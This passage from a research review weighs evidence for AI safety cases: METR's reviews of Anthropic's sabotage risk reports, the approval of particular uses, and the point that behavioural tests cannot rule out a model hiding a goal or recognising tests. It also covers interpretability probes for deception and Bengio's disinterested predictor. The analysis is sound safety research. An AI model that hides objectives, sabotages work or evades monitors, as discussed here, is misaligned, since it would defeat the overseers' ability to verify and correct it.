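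This scheme relies mostly on barriers and observed behaviour, so refuting a mechanistic explanation would do little to weaken OpenAI's case for the sealed environments. It would matter more for alignment tests if researchers had used the explanation to argue that a model wasn't merely recognising the tests. OpenAI's guidelines organise reassessment around incidents, but a refuted finding may not produce one. A safety case that relies on a mechanistic finding therefore also needs a rule for reopening the decision if the finding is refuted.

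OpenAI has also invited four outside organisations to examine its work on site. Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire will assess its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring, according to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, also from November. Goodfire is the interpretability company behind the recent work on readable neurons, so internal evidence could play a larger part.

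Anthropic makes its argument in risk reports. In a pilot report from summer 2025, it argued that the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was very low but not negligible, and that the same assessment applied to future models within a stated scope. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, reviewed the pilot (METR, 2025). It then reviewed the next sabotage report, on Opus 4.6, in both the original version of 11 February 2026 and the version Anthropic revised in March. For these reviews, Anthropic shared a draft of its internal review and five passages it had removed from the public version, and answered more than two dozen questions (METR, 2026).

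Much of the evidence METR lists is behavioural, including its own measurements of how long a software task Opus 4.6 can complete. Anthropic relies more on internal evidence than METR's list might suggest, since its audit of the same model used natural language autoencoders. The researchers' independent checks protect individual findings from a false description, but they don't show how much of the overall risk estimate would still hold if several findings failed together.

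*Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, October 2026) reports that METR questioned the methodology of Anthropic's risk report but agreed that the risk was low. METR's criticism is an undercutting defeater, meaning an objection to the support for a conclusion rather than to the conclusion itself. Anyone who relies on METR's agreement has to ask what METR's own reasons are and whether they would also apply to the next model.

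Timing is a separate weakness. Anthropic's August 2026 report sets out the models' capabilities, their behaviour and the measures against harm for each type of risk. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, points out that it covers events only up to 15 July. AISI's cybersecurity exercise, in which Mythos 5 attacked a real software project, took place later that month. Mowshowitz adds that the trust that helps govern Anthropic could have requested an external review of the report but hadn't done so.

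METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) is a pilot assessment of the risk that AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI might act against the companies' wishes. An assessor who sees evidence from several developers can notice when they all rely on the same untested assumption.

### Approving a use instead of a model

In *The Open-Box Fallacy*, Konrad, Adam and colleagues (2026) argue that regulators should stop treating an explanation of a model's internals as the decisive condition for approval. They accept that such explanations can reveal failures that tests miss, but object that they don't show whether a hospital or bank is using the system within sensible limits, or whether anyone will notice when it goes wrong. People authorise surgeons on the basis of exams, supervised practice, records of results and the power to withdraw a licence, without a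 theory of how surgeons think.

They propose to approve particular uses, because a model that is good at one task may be bad at a similar one. In a field experiment they cite, AI improved consultants' work on many tasks, but on one complex task the consultants who used it were 19 percentage points less likely to reach a correct answer. For each use, an assessor would check six conditions:

1. The approval covers a defined area of use.
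2. Someone independent can check the outputs.
3. The operator monitors the system after release.
4. A named party is responsible.
5. People affected by a decision can obtain reasons and appeal.
6. Stated events trigger restriction or withdrawal.

Each condition scores 1 if it is present and properly documented, and 0 otherwise. The overall result is the lowest of the six scores, so excellent monitoring can't make up for the lack of a way to appeal. Meeting all six conditions makes a system eligible for approval but doesn't guarantee it. Existing practice would often fail this test, even in medicine, where a review found that the documents for only 62 of 692 approved AI devices (9%) included a prospective study of how the device performs after release.

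This scheme handles a refuted explanation well in ordinary cases, because the approval never rested on the explanation alone. The bank could also list "the finding about the neurons fails" among the events that trigger a new review. Monitoring and withdrawal are most useful when failures are visible and the damage is limited. They offer much less protection against a model that behaves well until it can do serious harm, because the first visible failure could be catastrophic.

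Konrad and colleagues accept that inspecting a model's internals is plausibly the most direct way to detect deceptive goals, but deny that it should be a universal condition for approval. They cite a clinical study that found a gap of 53 percentage points between how well researchers could detect information about a hazard inside a model and how well the model's output reflected it. The gap is good evidence that researchers can't rely on internal information to correct a model, but weaker evidence against using that information to refuse approval, since a regulator who finds a deceptive goal doesn't have to repair the model.

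### What behavioural evidence leaves open

*Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* (Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) starts from the harder case of a model that hides a goal during testing. Such a model can produce exactly the same test record as a model with no such goal, so a developer can't tell which one it has by running more tests of the same kind.

A study of 21 laws, guidelines and other instruments concluded that many assume evidence that independent assessors can't currently obtain. It ranks access to a model on five levels, from observing its outputs to inspecting its weights and beyond, and finds an "audit gap" when an instrument's claims require a higher level of access than outside assessors normally have. One example is California's SB-53, which asks developers to address catastrophic risks but relies on their own disclosures. An earlier bill,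 which the governor vetoed, would have required a third party to judge safety.

Seth and Sankarapu call a safety claim fragile if independent assessors can't reproduce the check, or if the evidence is the wrong kind to support it. A fragile claim may still be true. They consider behavioural tests sufficient for bounded claims, such as limits on bias or evidence that a model has some capability, but not for showing that a model has no hidden objective.

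Their remedy is a pilot scheme in which a developer makes a precise claim, for example that a model reliably refuses to give detailed help with biological weapons. Besides the usual refusal rates, it supplies three kinds of internal evidence:

- A probe that detects whether the relevant property is present. If an assessor picks one example with the property and one without, the probe must score the first higher at least 95% of the time.
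- An activation-patching result that identifies parts of the model whose removal clearly reduces refusals.
- A comparison showing that the probe's direction, or the circuit, appeared during safety training.

An independent assessor repeats the work inside secure hardware that keeps the weights secret, and publishes the result even if the evidence fails. Seth and Sankarapu think this is feasible today for probes and smaller patching experiments on models with 7 to 70 billion weights. The full scheme is still not feasible for the largest models.

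Seth and Sankarapu take seriously the objection that this could replace fragile behavioural evidence with fragile mechanistic evidence. A developer might train a model to have a tidy circuit that contributes little to its behaviour. They reply that agreement among three methods is better evidence than any one of them. That depends on whether the methods can fail independently. If the probe detects a style of wording instead of dangerous content, a comparison that follows the same probe through training may repeat the mistake, just as refuting the finding in the bank's second case also removed much of the support from the tests.

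The pilot scheme also excludes claims that assessors can't check against labelled examples, as they can check refusals on a set of labelled prompts. It therefore excludes the claim "This model has no hidden objective", because nobody can label examples of a goal that nobody has identified. Seth and Sankarapu cite probes that caught 95–99% of strategically deceptive answers while wrongly flagging 1% of honest ones. This is useful evidence about the kinds of deception tested, but it doesn't identify every goal a model might hide.

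Konrad and colleagues, like Seth and Sankarapu, accept tests for narrow claims and want some internal evidence about deception. Konrad and colleagues' rule would withhold approval from a use whose outputs nobody can check, though an accountable person could still use the system for advice. The two papers disagree on whether a regulator should ever accept a general claim about a model's goals. Seth and Sankarapu want to find out whether better evidence can support such claims, and say that governments should narrow their demands if the pilot fails. They would also revise their view if behavioural tests began to catch hidden objectives routinely before release.

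### Whether looking inside would be reliable enough

A common argument for internal evidence is that a deceptive model can easily produce the answers people want, but its computation would be much harder to fake. Nanda once accepted this argument but rejected it in 2025. He thinks people who make it hold behavioural tests to a strict standard but overlook equally serious problems with internal evidence, such as superposition and the errors of current tools. He expects neither approach to be highly reliable for AI systems far more capable than people, unless there are major breakthroughs.

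Nanda still wants developers to use interpretability, as one imperfect safeguard among several. Its errors may differ from those of other methods, so it could catch cases that they miss. Researchers can also go beyond ordinary tests with other methods, such as editing a model's written reasoning so that the model appears to have concluded it isn't being tested, or questioning many copies that can't coordinate and looking for inconsistencies. He is less sure about the long run, because large numbers of capable AIs doing research might find methods that people wouldn't.

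Hendrycks and Hiscott are more pessimistic about mechanistic work. In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025), they compare neural networks to the weather, which meteorologists predict without following each molecule. Their main argument is that a large model's weights can fill terabytes, so an explanation short enough for a person to hold in mind must omit nearly everything. It will tend to keep the general patterns and lose the rare cases, which are often the dangerous ones.

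They support this with past interpretability research. Saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that supposedly matter to a classifier, barely changed when researchers set layers of the network to random values. A neuron in BERT seemed to respond to one clear kind of sentence in one collection of texts, but responded to different kinds in another. A 2023 study of Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion weights, took months to find components involved in a single task, and those components worked less well when the task's format changed slightly.

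Mechanistic explanations have a worse record for general claims than for limited ones. Compact proofs and ARC's estimators don't need an explanation short enough for a person to remember, and an auditor looking for a backdoor needs only a useful clue. Goodfire's results on neurons, which came after the article, suggest that some of the earlier difficulty was due to older network designs and methods of study. But none of this addresses the point about rare cases, which matter most for a guarantee that a model will never deceive anyone.

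Hendrycks and Hiscott instead recommend representation engineering, which studies patterns across many neurons. Researchers have used it to make models more honest and more resistant to attack. It is less ambitious than tracing every mechanism, but it still relies on an interpretation of the model's activations, so safety cases that use it need the same checks as Anthropic's steering experiment.

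### An argument from training

A developer can also argue that its training method makes a model unlikely to have a harmful goal, whatever mechanism the model ends up with. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) make this argument for a proposed system that only estimates how likely statements are to be true. They call the system disinterested because its training gives it no stake in what happens after it answers.

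Predictions can influence the events they predict. If a system announces that a bank will probably fail, customers may withdraw their money and cause the failure. A developer that kept whichever version of the system made the most accurate forecasts after release might therefore select one that brings about what it predicts. Bengio and colleagues rule this out by training the predictor on a fixed dataset and never rewarding it for the effects of its answers. The predictor may still learn to predict those effects, as long as nobody selects it for causing them.

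Most text in the training data is rewritten as a record that someone said something, such as "an article stated that the bank is sound". Only measurements, proofs and the results of computations are treated as direct facts. The predictor has to estimate separately whether the bank is sound, which should discourage it from imitating people, including their goals and deceptions. It is trained to match the Bayesian posterior, the set of probabilities that follows from a starting set of beliefs and all the data.

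A guardrail then checks each answer before release. It uses the predictor to estimate how much the answer would raise the odds of a specified harm compared with giving no answer. If the increase reaches a threshold, the guardrail withholds the answer. Because the guardrail relies on the predictor's estimates, a dangerous predictor would have to underestimate harm, usually on many related questions. Bengio and colleagues argue that such coordinated errors are rare among all possible predictors and that training does not directly favour them.

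Their theorem groups predictors into bands with similar training error. Let R be the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band before training, and C a limit on how many times training can multiply that share. The chance that training produces a dangerous predictor is the average of the shares in all the bands, weighted by how likely training is to end in each band. No share exceeds C × R after training, so the average can't either:

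chance of a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R

If one predictor in a billion is dangerous and training multiplies that share by at most 1,000, the chance of getting a dangerous predictor is at most one in a million. If training could multiply the share by a billion, the bound would be 1, which rules nothing out. The theorem is simple algebra, and the safety argument depends on whether C and R are small enough. Bengio and colleagues give reasons to expect that they are, but have not measured either number for a real system.

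The argument that R is small is clearest when errors are independent. If a harm requires 100 particular mistakes and each has a probability of one half, the chance of making them all is about 1 in 10^30. But a single misconception in a neural network could cause all 100 mistakes at once, which would make the true chance far higher. R would also be hard to measure by sampling, since networks with random weights almost never have the low error of a trained one.

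Bengio and colleagues use symmetry to try to make the requirement on training precise. In one example, a marker moves left or right along a line of whole numbers, and the published prediction influences which way it goes. A predictor that steers the marker to 5 would push it right from both −3 and 3. The symmetry requires opposite pushes from those two places, so it excludes this predictor. It doesn't exclude one that steers the marker to 0, because 0 is its own mirror image. Bengio and colleagues require the symmetry only of the training process, since a partly trained predictor will make asymmetric errors.

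They are explicit about what their result leaves out. It doesn't cover:

- harm from honest mistakes caused by too little data or computation;
- deliberate misuse, or inputs designed to manipulate the system;
- AI agents that others build on top of the predictor, or several predictors that interact;
- data or starting beliefs that someone has designed to steer the predictor towards harm.

The theorem also measures danger by the ideal posterior's probabilities rather than by real outcomes. If the data contain too little information about some hazard, even a perfectly honest predictor may underestimate it. Bengio and colleagues therefore have to assume separately that the guardrail would be adequate if the predictor matched the posterior exactly.

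Refuting any account of the predictor's neurons would not affect this argument, because the argument doesn't use one. It does depend on an account of training, so a configuration error that let the effects of answers influence training would undercut the guarantee even if the predictor passed every test. Such errors happen. In 2026, Anthropic found that some of its training runs had rewarded or penalised written reasoning, which was against its own policy. The predictor's training procedure cannot yet be fully audited, because Bengio and colleagues give only a set of requirements for the step that turns raw text into labelled records.
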